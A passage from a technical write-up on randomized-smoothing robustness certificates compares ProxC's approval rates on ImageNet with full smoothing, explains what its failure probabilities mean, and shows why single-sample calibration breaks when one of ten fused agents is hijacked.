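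The savings therefore come mainly at small radii. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, ProxC approved 58.56% of inputs at r = 0.25, compared with 78.96% for full smoothing, and 37.54% at r = 0.5, compared with 68.44%. A version that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input can also work at r = 0.75, where it approved 38.9%, compared with 59.8% for full smoothing. The copies have to be processed only once.

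The failure probabilities in these methods describe different events. The 0.1% in ordinary smoothing comes from the defender's random sampling, while the probability in *PROVEN* comes from the perturbation. ProxC's 5% is an average, so the rate may be higher for one class or one calibration set. In one test without any attack, the rate was 5.79%. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that such an average guarantee cannot be compared directly with a guarantee for each input.

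ProxC allows noise other than Gaussian, so a fusion centre could show the low-compute test a random subset of agents, but the single-sample calibration could not then guarantee an approval rate of 5% when one of ten agents is hijacked. By Levine and Feizi's theorem, that agent can change the rate by at least 10 percentage points, even if the test uses only one agent at a time. The calibration would therefore need a rate below −5% on clean inputs, which is impossible.
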